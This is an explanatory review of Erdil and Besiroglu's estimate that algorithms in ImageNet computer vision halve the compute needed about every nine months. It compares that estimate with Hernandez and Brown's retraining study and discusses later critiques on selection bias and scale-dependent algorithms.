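# Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision

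## The measurement problem and the data

In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu asked how much of the past decade's improvement in computer vision came from better algorithms, and how much from larger training runs and more training images. They estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

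Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Algorithmic progress in computer vision is hard to measure because algorithms improved while computation and training data also grew. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current wave of interest in the field, trained in 2012 on two graphics processors for five to six days. NoisyStudent, the most accurate image classifier of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). NoisyStudent is far more accurate, partly because of seven years of ideas about how to build and train networks and partly because of the extra chips. "Algorithmic progress" refers to the contribution of those ideas, and in practice it is a residual, the improvement that neither more computation nor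 more training images explains.

### ImageNet, training compute and efficiency

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, 14.2 million in all according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). When researchers refer to the ImageNet benchmark, they usually mean a smaller, fixed subset used in a yearly competition from 2010. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some categories are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers on an online marketplace checked the labels.

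Each photograph has one correct label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's first guess is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%. The 2010 winner, which did not use deep learning, had an error of 28.2%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. During training, each image makes a forward pass through the network, which produces a guess, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's parameters so that the guess improves. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together cost three times the forward pass. Teams run through the whole training set many times, and each run through it is an epoch. This gives

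training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × epochs × training images.

For AlexNet, the figures are 0.77 billion operations, 90 epochs and 1.28 million images, which comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Faster or cheaper chips change how long these operations take and what they cost, but not how many there are, so the measure excludes hardware progress.

One algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same accuracy with half the training compute. OpenAI has compared gains in efficiency to inflation in reverse, because a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. Compute from different years therefore needs adjusting before it can be added or compared. Effective compute makes this adjustment by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If efficiency doubles every 16 months and a laboratory's training runs stay the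 same size, its effective compute also doubles every 16 months.

### Retraining the old models

The figure of 16 months comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the work that Erdil and Besiroglu set out to revisit. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy fixed and measured how far the compute needed to reach it fell. They took open-source code for 15 well-known networks, including AlexNet, and trained each one with the settings that came with the code and very little tuning. They then noted the epoch at which each network first matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% top-5. The makers of a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, supplied its figures. Six of the sixteen networks illustrate the results.

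| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image (forward pass) | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving relative to AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 25 |
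| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44 |

By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or one every 16 months by Hernandez and Brown's estimate. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, would have yielded a factor of 11 over the same period. Most of EfficientNet's saving came from a 22-fold drop in the number of epochs, while the operations per image only halved. GoogLeNet needed more operations per image than AlexNet but used less compute overall because it needed only an eleventh of the epochs.

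Hernandez and Brown attributed the gains to several ideas. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors had credited it with a 14-fold saving on a different network. Others were residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers), sparser connections between units, automated search for good architectures, and a better match between network size and the difficulty of the target. Hernandez and Brown did not try to divide the 44-fold saving precisely among these ideas, since the individual savings may not simply multiply.

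They also repeated the exercise in less depth with ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9% top-5) as the target. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in about four years, and they gave the halving time as 17 months. Progress was faster in machine translation, where the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

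The estimated 44-fold saving is less certain than it looks. Most networks train with a learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, that drops in steps, and many of the newer networks initially reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown then smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet. This barely changed the final accuracies, but it often raised the measured savings by a factor of two to four, which is large relative to a total of 44. The estimate also depends on when AlexNet's training ended, because AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its creators had stopped there.

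Other biases lower the estimate. Researchers designed the later networks for the best possible final accuracy and had no reason to make them reach a mediocre one quickly. The retrained AlexNet also started from better initial parameters than the original did. Finally, the method measures only progress made after AlexNet, so it leaves out the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown considered this omission the most serious, and on balance they regarded 44 as an underestimate.

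### The choice of target

VGG-11 shows a deeper difficulty. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, it finished at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, nearly eight points above AlexNet, but their measure counts it as a step backwards because it needed 1.4 times as much compute to reach AlexNet's level. If the target had been 86%, there would be no AlexNet figure to divide by, because AlexNet as designed does not reach that accuracy in 90 epochs. A much larger AlexNet might reach it, but nobody has trained one, and the compute it would need might be enormous.

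Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection was that the measured pace of algorithmic progress depends on the chosen performance target. Algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old design can reach it with somewhat more compute. If the target is hard, the old design may not reach it with any amount of compute, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. Between these extremes, they argued, the measured pace can differ by about a factor of ten, and the method provides no way to determine which target is right.

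Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same thing, and they were surprised at how well their two halving times agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their targets were 79.1% and 92.9% top-5, at a time when NoisyStudent had reached 98.7%, so neither tested the region near the frontier, which is where Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted halving times shrink most steeply. Hernandez and Brown also saw that for a capability nobody had reached before, the comparison with older methods might "just yield an astronomical number". For such cases they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute, and they suggested that fitted scaling laws could stand in for training runs too expensive to carry out. (A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's error falls as compute or data grows.)

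Erdil and Besiroglu took an approach close to that suggestion. They collected the accuracies that the original teams had published, along with each model's year, training compute and number of training images, and fitted a single formula to all of them without retraining any models. Comparisons between models from the same year with different amounts of compute help estimate the effect of compute, while comparisons between models with similar compute from different years help estimate the effect of the ideas developed in between. This method doesn't require choosing a target accuracy, because results at every level of accuracy enter the same fit.

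Using published results also means that each method appears at the scale its designers intended. Retraining cannot guarantee this. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell by a further factor of 2.1, so about half of the compute ResNet-50 had used to reach it was due to the model's excess size. The drawback of published results is that they don't come from a controlled experiment. Each team chose both its compute budget and its methods, and if the teams with the biggest budgets also had the best ideas, the effects of the two will be hard to separate statistically.

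Thompson and colleagues had tried a rough version of the approach. They related ImageNet error to the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and added a time trend as a check. Computation alone explained 43% of the variance in performance, and the trend explained another 12%. They estimated that three years of algorithmic improvement was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, which means the computation needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every 11 months. They were unsure how to interpret this, because they thought the trend might describe catching up with old results better than improving on the best ones. They also noted that finding better algorithms may itself take more computing power.

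### The published results

Erdil and Besiroglu's data came from the collection that Thompson and colleagues had built by searching a preprint server for papers with results on standard benchmarks and extracting the figures by hand. For ImageNet, the collection covered 166 models from 127 papers, but many papers did not report compute. Only 62 models had a count of operations per pass, and 43 had enough detail about hardware and training time to estimate compute. Since 35 had both, at most 70 had either.

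Erdil and Besiroglu extended Thompson's collection and worked with 124 models. The original had compute figures for only 70, so 124 is very probably the size after the extension. Data were also thin in a related project that built on the same collection. For *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson assembled 151 models from 2012 to 2021 across ImageNet and a second benchmark for locating objects in images, and their regressions for image classification used 96.

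Three rules narrowed the selection of models for the nine-month estimate. Each paper contributes at most three models, which limits the weight of a single idea published in many sizes. Re-implementations are excluded because they give an old design a new date and the benefit of later know-how. Models from automated architecture search are also excluded, because the compute for the final training run omits the many candidate networks trained during the search and so understates the total. (EfficientNet-b0, the end point of Hernandez and Brown's trend, came from such a search.) Most of the remaining models date from the later years of the decade.

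Training compute had to come from estimates for much of this sample. Where a paper describes the architecture and the number of epochs, the formula given earlier for AlexNet applies. Where it reports only hardware and training time, the estimate is

training compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that a real training run achieves. Papers rarely state it, and Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3. To take a graphics card that Thompson and colleagues use as an example, the NVIDIA 1080 Ti has a peak speed of 10.6 trillion operations a second. At a utilisation of 0.3, one such card performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in a day, roughly the whole of AlexNet's training.

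If the true utilisation in some run was 0.45, the compute estimate for that run is too low by a third. Random errors of this size do little harm, since compute in the sample ranges over several orders of magnitude. Errors that followed a trend would matter more. If teams became better at using their chips' full capacity over the decade, assuming a constant 0.3 would understate the compute used by later models, and the fit would count the difference as algorithmic progress.

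The figures for training data are exact but hardly vary. More than half of the models trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, so comparing them doesn't show what a larger training set would have done. The only evidence about the effect of more data comes from the minority of models that used more. Most of those trained first on a larger, more varied collection and then on ImageNet, which is different from training on more ImageNet images. Erdil and Besiroglu tried adding a term to their formula for how well training on one collection carries over to another, but left it out because it did not improve the fit. Their formula therefore treats an image from any collection the same as one from ImageNet.

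## The model and what it found

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from its year, its training compute and its number of training images. It multiplies a factor for compute by a factor for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α1 + αyear × (year − 2012) + αcompute × ln(compute)

D = β1 + βyear × (year − 2012) + βdata × ln(images)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and images are measured as multiples of the amounts AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Because the factors multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy, however plentiful the other is.

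The model uses the year as a proxy for better algorithms. The coefficient αyear measures compute-augmenting progress, meaning ideas that have the same effect as multiplying the training compute. The coefficient βyear measures data-augmenting progress, meaning ideas that have the same effect as multiplying the number of training images. The effects are easiest to read as odds, which are a factor's value divided by its distance from 1.

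| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α1 | 0.889 | compute factor of 71% for AlexNet's compute in 2012 |
| αyear | 0.159 | each year multiplies the odds of the compute factor by 1.17 |
| αcompute | 0.154 | ten times the compute multiplies those odds by 1.43 |
| β1 | 1.783 | data factor of 86% for ImageNet's standard training set in 2012 |
| βyear | 0.019 | each year multiplies the odds of the data factor by 1.02 |
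| βdata | 0.063 | ten times the images multiplies those odds by 1.16 |

For AlexNet's compute and images in 2012, the formula predicts a top-1 accuracy of 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%. The actual figure was about 63%. With the same compute and images but the algorithms of 2022, the two factors rise to 0.923 and 0.878, and predicted accuracy rises by 20 percentage points to 81%.

The formula also implies a ceiling on accuracy. As compute grows without limit, the compute factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches the data factor, which is about 86% with 2012 algorithms and ImageNet's standard training set. Ten times as many images would raise the ceiling by less than two percentage points.

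### The link to scaling laws

When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x. Making that substitution in both factors, and ignoring the tiny product of the two errors, gives

error ≈ a / compute^0.154 + b / images^0.063,

where a and b shrink every year as algorithms improve. This closely resembles the scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which relates a language model's prediction error to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

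error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

The vision formula uses compute where the language law uses parameters, and it allows the constants to fall over time. It also omits E, the error that would remain with unlimited compute and data, so it assumes that accuracy would then reach 100%. That can't be quite right for ImageNet, because Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that perhaps 1% to 2% of its images are wrongly labelled. They thought the omission mattered little for describing the past decade, since the best models were only slightly above 90% accuracy.

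A stronger assumption is that algorithms and compute can substitute for each other at a fixed rate. In the formula, a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for every team. In practice, some ideas may help only with a large compute budget. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged that they assumed the rate was fixed rather than inferring this from the data. Teams in the same year tend to have broadly similar compute budgets, so the sample contains few unusual combinations, such as recent methods with very little compute, that could show how algorithms and compute interact. They advised against using the formula to predict the accuracy of such combinations.

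### The halving time

The nine-month figure follows from two coefficients. Better algorithms raise C by αyear each year. Halving the compute lowers C by αcompute × ln 2. The halving time is the time it takes for the gain to cancel the loss:

halving time = ln 2 × αcompute / αyear.

With the point estimates, this is 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is an average from bootstrapping, which refits the formula many times to models drawn at random from the original sample, some of them more than once. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is. The results are skewed, so their average need not match the best single fit.

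A halving time of nine months means effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year at constant spending. The estimate clearly shows progress, but the rate is very uncertain. The ends of the 95% interval, 4 and 25 months, correspond to growth of about 8-fold and 1.4-fold a year. Over a decade, these rates compound to gains of about a billion-fold and 28-fold.

The paper also states the result as an expansion of effective compute by 100.96% a year. This is a logarithmic rate, the ratio αyear / αcompute, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year. An ordinary growth rate of 101% would mean only about a doubling each year, and a halving time of twelve months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses a logarithmic rate, but its figure is 0.92 a year, a factor of 2.5, because it starts from the average halving time of nine months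 instead of the ratio of the coefficients.

The equivalent rate for data is 37.64% a year, or a factor of about 1.5, with a 95% interval from −47% to 134%. Zero is well inside that interval, and the top is above the central estimate for compute, so the result is compatible with either no data-augmenting progress or rapid progress.

### Difficulties in fitting the formula

The sample was so small and noisy that very different sets of coefficients fitted it almost equally well. The likelihood, which measures how well a set of coefficients accounts for the data, had several local maxima far apart. The usual shortcut for calculating standard errors assumes a single clear maximum and gave unreliable and inconsistent answers here, so the paper relies on bootstrapping.

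Bootstrapping did not remove the problem. Depending on the exact version of the formula, between 2% and 5% of the refits settled on one of the other peaks, which inflated the standard errors. A 95% interval discards only the most extreme 2.5% of refits at each end, so these stray fits may well affect its endpoints. The published intervals show some sign of instability. Two intervals from the same refits should agree, but the paper's interval for the yearly rate, 24.6% to 215%, implies halving times of roughly 34 to 4 months, while its interval for the halving time itself stops at 25 months.

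More than half the models used the same training set, so the sample alone was not enough to determine the data coefficients. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the sample about which values are plausible. Their estimates of the data coefficients partly reflect those assumptions.

They also assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress. They would have preferred to estimate efficiency separately for each year, but most of the models came from the later years, so the early estimates would have been too erratic. The nine-month figure is therefore an average for the decade, and the data are too sparse to show whether progress was steady, sped up or slowed down.

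### Dividing the credit

A halving time describes how fast algorithms improved. Their share of the total improvement also depends on how much compute and data grew. Calculating that share is complicated because adding better algorithms, more compute or more data raises accuracy less when accuracy is already high. Suppose a team has ImageNet's standard training set and gains both ten years of algorithms and 1,000 times AlexNet's compute. The point estimates predict the following accuracies.

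| | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times AlexNet's compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 2022 algorithms | 81.0% | 85.3% |

If the team adopts the new algorithms before adding compute, the algorithms contribute 20.3 points and the compute 4.3. If it adds compute first, the compute contributes 14.3 points and the algorithms 10.4. Neither order is more correct than the other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide winnings among cooperating players, averages over the possible orders. By this measure, algorithms contribute about 15.3 points and compute 9.3, or 62% and 38% of the gain.

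Erdil and Besiroglu did the same with compute, algorithms and data, which can be added in six orders. They applied the method to eleven pairs of well-known models. Five of the pairs show the range. BiT-L and ViT-e are later models that used much larger image collections.

| Pair of models | Algorithms | Compute | Data | Algorithms: compute-augmenting part | Algorithms: data-augmenting part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
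| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change | 59.7% | 5.2% |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change | 64.7% | 5.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 36.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 27.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 4.4% |

Across the eleven pairs, the share due to algorithms ranges from 25% to 71%. Erdil and Besiroglu summarised the split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. A simple average of the pairs gives about 43% compute, 41% algorithms and 17% data, so their summary somewhat overstates the share due to algorithms and understates the share due to data. No single split deserves much weight, because the pairs overlap and the result depends heavily on which models one compares.

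Algorithms have a larger share in the early comparisons, while compute and data have a larger share in the later ones. The algorithmic share falls because later teams greatly increased their compute and data. The formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so it cannot detect a slowdown.

Within the share for algorithms, compute-augmenting progress contributes between 4 and 11 times as much as data-augmenting progress. The yearly rates alone could not establish this, because even a small rise in effective data could matter a lot if data were the main bottleneck. The Shapley calculation shows that it does not matter much on the fitted curves. Similarly, in the paper's simulated predictions, accuracy rises much faster over time for a model that is short of compute than for one that is short of data. But these multiples depend on the weak data coefficients, so the finding that algorithms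 mostly save compute is less certain than the percentages suggest.

The choice of accuracy scale makes little difference to the results. Rises from 60% to 70% and from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but the second removes a far larger share of the remaining errors. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, which takes this into account, and the share due to algorithms ranged from 24% to 71%. The share for AlexNet to ViT-e changed only from 41.6% to 40.2%.

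### Nine months and sixteen

Hernandez and Brown had earlier estimated a halving time of 16 months, nearly twice as long. Over the seven years they studied, a halving every nine months would have reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet about 650-fold. They measured a 44-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 15 to explain.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute part of the gap to the low target. Readers can check this against the fitted curves, because the paper reports the halving time they imply for different targets.

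| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

AlexNet's 63% accuracy is between the top two rows. (The paper's main text gives it as 36.7%, which is evidently the error rate.) The fit therefore implies a halving time of under eight months for a target at AlexNet's level, so the low target cannot account for a figure of sixteen months. Hernandez and Brown's harder target gave 17 months, which also suggests that the low target is not the explanation.

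The table shows that halving times for a fixed accuracy target become misleading near the accuracy ceiling. The halving time of 8.1 months counts only compute-augmenting progress. For a fixed target, data-augmenting progress also helps by raising the ceiling, and near the ceiling a small rise greatly reduces the compute needed. Matching the 81% of the earlier example with 2012 algorithms would take about 380,000 times AlexNet's compute, but ten years of compute-augmenting progress accounts for a factor of only about 30,000. According to the point estimates, no amount of compute could have reached 88% on the standard training set until about 2023. The halving time of 0.67 months results from the formula's ceiling, and nobody has observed algorithms improving at that pace. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that their fitted curves for matching well-known models may extend beyond the range in which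 the formula is valid.

The paper's other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software, so AlexNet also benefited from years of improvement in the libraries that run neural networks on graphics processors. Their comparison therefore leaves out those improvements, which could count as algorithmic progress. In *cuDNN*, Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) reported that a library of optimised routines from the chipmaker NVIDIA improved the performance of a popular framework by 36% on a standard model.

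Both studies measure compute in operations, so a faster library or chip mostly leaves the number of operations unchanged. Hernandez and Brown therefore listed better use of the processors among the gains they had not counted. If a team uses the time it saves for a longer training run, that run takes more operations, and the formula correctly attributes the improvement to compute.

Some routines do reduce the number of operations. *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes a way to apply a small image filter with 16 multiplications instead of the standard method's 36. Even this reduction would not show up in a count based on the network's architecture, because such a count assumes the standard method.

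Erdil and Besiroglu inferred some models' compute from training time, assuming a constant utilisation of 0.3. For those models, software that makes better use of the chips can look like a better algorithm and so affect the nine-month estimate. This is mostly a measurement error, and it is too small to close the gap. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so for a 15-fold improvement it would have to rise from about 6% to 90% over the period.

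The two explanations therefore leave most of the difference unexplained. The rest may need no further explanation, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu described the two estimates as consistent. Their data point to faster progress than Hernandez and Brown found, but are too noisy to establish it.

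## What the estimate does and does not show

The interval of 4 to 25 months measures the uncertainty from a small and noisy sample, assuming the formula is correct. Critics have mostly attacked the formula's assumptions, usually in response to a later paper on language models rather than the ImageNet estimate. That paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, uses the same approach.

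Ho and colleagues analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used the language-model scaling law that the vision formula resembles, and modelled algorithmic progress as multiplying both the number of parameters and the amount of training text by a constant factor each year. Training compute for a language model is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

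Both papers assume that all teams in a given year have equally good algorithms, and that these algorithms are worth the same multiple of compute at any scale. Objections to these assumptions apply to the vision paper too, but the numbers in those objections come from work on language models and are much harder to apply to vision.

### Better teams and bigger budgets

In any year some teams have better algorithms than others, and a team may choose its budget partly based on how good its algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this affects Ho and colleagues' estimate. If the teams with the best algorithms also have the largest budgets, their models do well for both reasons, but only the budgets appear in the data. The fit therefore overestimates the effect of scale and attributes too little of the decade's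 improvement to algorithms. If the teams with the best algorithms have smaller budgets, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill proved a version of this for training data alone, showing that the bias in the estimated rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between hidden quality and training set size. The proof assumes that training sets grew, more data helps, algorithms improved, and the correlation is not too strongly negative.

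The sign of the correlation is hard to guess. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a firm with better methods may be able to lead the field with a modest dataset and have no reason to pay for more data.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated performance using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% with a correlation of +0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between teams, which Whitfill had to assume.

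Whitfill also looked for signs of bias in the real estimates. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so cannot be biased by selection, give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of more training text. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, Whitfill concluded, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues had overstated progress about ninefold. Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their sample, and Whitfill accepted that the two figures could differ for many reasons besides selection.

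Whitfill's own equations suggest that selection can't be the main one. They imply that

yearly coefficient + exponent × yearly growth in log data

comes out the same with or without the bias. Selection only moves credit between the two terms, so an exponent that is too low goes with a yearly coefficient that is too high. The simulation results imply that training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, if selection alone had pushed the exponent down from 0.37 to 0.04, the true yearly coefficient would have to be negative, and algorithms would have been getting worse.

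Anson Ho, the language-model paper's first author, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho still thought that efficiency gains of several times a year were plausible for language models, partly because estimates from different methods all allow for rapid progress. But the estimates Ho compared all come from observational data, so their agreement does little to rule out a shared bias.

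Whitfill considered the lesson relevant to almost all observational estimates, and it clearly applies to the vision paper, where the direction of the bias is also unknown. Large industrial laboratories may have had both the most chips and the best researchers, in which case the true halving time is shorter than nine months. Publication may have the opposite effect, because a small network probably needs to be unusually accurate for its size to be worth a paper, while a huge one can be published for setting a record.

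A modest bias in the compute coefficient would meaningfully change the halving time. The halving times below correspond to different possible true values of the coefficient. They assume, for illustration, that compute in the vision sample grew threefold a year, and they ignore the data factor. They also hold the total yearly improvement fixed, as Whitfill's equations require.

| True compute coefficient | Implied yearly coefficient | Halving time (months) |
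| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.196 | 5 |
| 0.154 (the published estimate) | 0.159 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0.108 | 15 |
| 0.229 (top of the published interval) | 0.077 | 25 |

The published interval already covers a range this wide, but its width comes from the small sample. A larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the selection bias.

The vision counterpart to Whitfill's check would be to train one network design with one recipe at many levels of compute and compare the resulting exponent with 0.154. For a fair comparison, the experiment must keep the training images fixed and measure accuracy in the same way. Many scaling studies first subtract an error that no amount of compute could remove, which makes the exponent larger, but Erdil and Besiroglu assumed no such floor. Controlled experiments also disagree. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and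 colleagues (2025) cite compute exponents for language models from 0.092 to 0.154, from studies that used different text and split it into units differently. A spread of that size in vision would cover halving times from a few months to more than a year. The check could therefore expose a ninefold error, but it probably couldn't distinguish a halving time of nine months from one of fifteen.

### Methods that work better at scale

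Some improvements help at every size. Quicksort, for example, sorts almost any long list faster than the simpler bubble sort. Other improvements help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. An algorithm with a large fixed overhead can do worse than a cruder one on small problems and much better on large ones. Erdil and Besiroglu raised this possibility, citing Paul Christiano's question about how much progress in chess engines came from adapting to bigger computers.

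Erdil and Besiroglu's formula doesn't allow the compute saved by an innovation to depend on the scale at which it is used. Suppose a new network design is no better than the old one at AlexNet's compute, but raises the compute coefficient from 0.154 to 0.18. At 1,000 times AlexNet's compute, the old design would need about three times as much compute to match the new one, and at a million times, about ten times as much. If budgets grow every year, the new design's measured efficiency relative to the old one also rises every year, even if nothing else is invented.

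Gundlach and colleagues tested whether something like this happened in language models, where Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small Transformer, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (an older design that processes text one step at a time), cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings.

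They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, improvements to Transformers after 2017 barely changed how performance scaled. Another change whose value depends on scale was the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

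Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the corrected rule a factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues calculated each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain they reconstructed. The figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times their total. The difference might come from better data, smaller innovations they did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

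The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho accepted that scale dependence matters but objected to projecting an earlier version of the results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Better tuning could also shrink the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, since few people have tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long considered one basic training method much worse than its main rival for Transformers, until the right settings nearly eliminated the difference.

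A method like Ho and colleagues' does not necessarily mistake scaling for invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. It argues that if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the method will show tenfold algorithmic progress after 2018. But a 2025 model in that world would be no better than a 2018 Transformer with the same compute, and a fit to data with enough such pairs would show no progress. Real samples have few of these pairs because compute and date rise together. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose, so their sample provided little basis for distinguishing steady invention from a change in how models scale.

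The measured rate also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. In Gundlach and colleagues' projections, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern Transformers grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to a plain Transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

There is little direct evidence on how compute savings in vision depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two tests by Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a small 1989 network that read handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error by more than half with no extra compute or data, so some of what the field has since learned helps even at a tiny scale. A miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the old network performed badly, so at least one celebrated design works well only at a larger scale. Neither test shows how savings changed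 between the amount of compute used for AlexNet and the amounts used ten years later. Measuring that would require training convolutional networks (AlexNet's type) and vision transformers on ImageNet, with equally modern methods and at several matched compute levels.

Hernandez and Brown's retraining of VGG-11 on ImageNet also hints that architectures scale differently, since VGG-11 was less efficient than AlexNet at reaching AlexNet's accuracy but had a much higher final accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks from automated architecture search partly because they expected those networks to scale differently too.

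The estimate uses each model at its published size, which is fair to large-scale methods but doesn't separate the benefit of the method from that of scale. The nine-month figure therefore applies to teams whose compute budgets grew with the field's. A team that kept AlexNet's budget throughout probably gained less. The difference may be large in language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses earlier figures by Gundlach's team to calculate that the doubling time for efficiency lengthens from about 7 months to about 13 if compute stays at 10¹⁸ operations.

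### Compute as a source of better algorithms

Scale dependence is one way in which compute and algorithms can be complements, each making the other more valuable. The vision formula treats them as substitutes, and there is a mathematical reason why the sample can't test this. Let K be a team's compute and A the efficiency of its algorithms, in units chosen so that a typical team has K = A. A standard way to combine them is

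output = (½K^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a low value of ρ means that neither can easily replace the other. When K and A are close, this is approximately

ln(output) ≈ ½ ln K + ½ ln A + (ρ/8)(ln K − ln A)².

Only the last term depends on ρ, and it is close to zero for a typical team, so estimating ρ would require unusual models, which the sample lacks.

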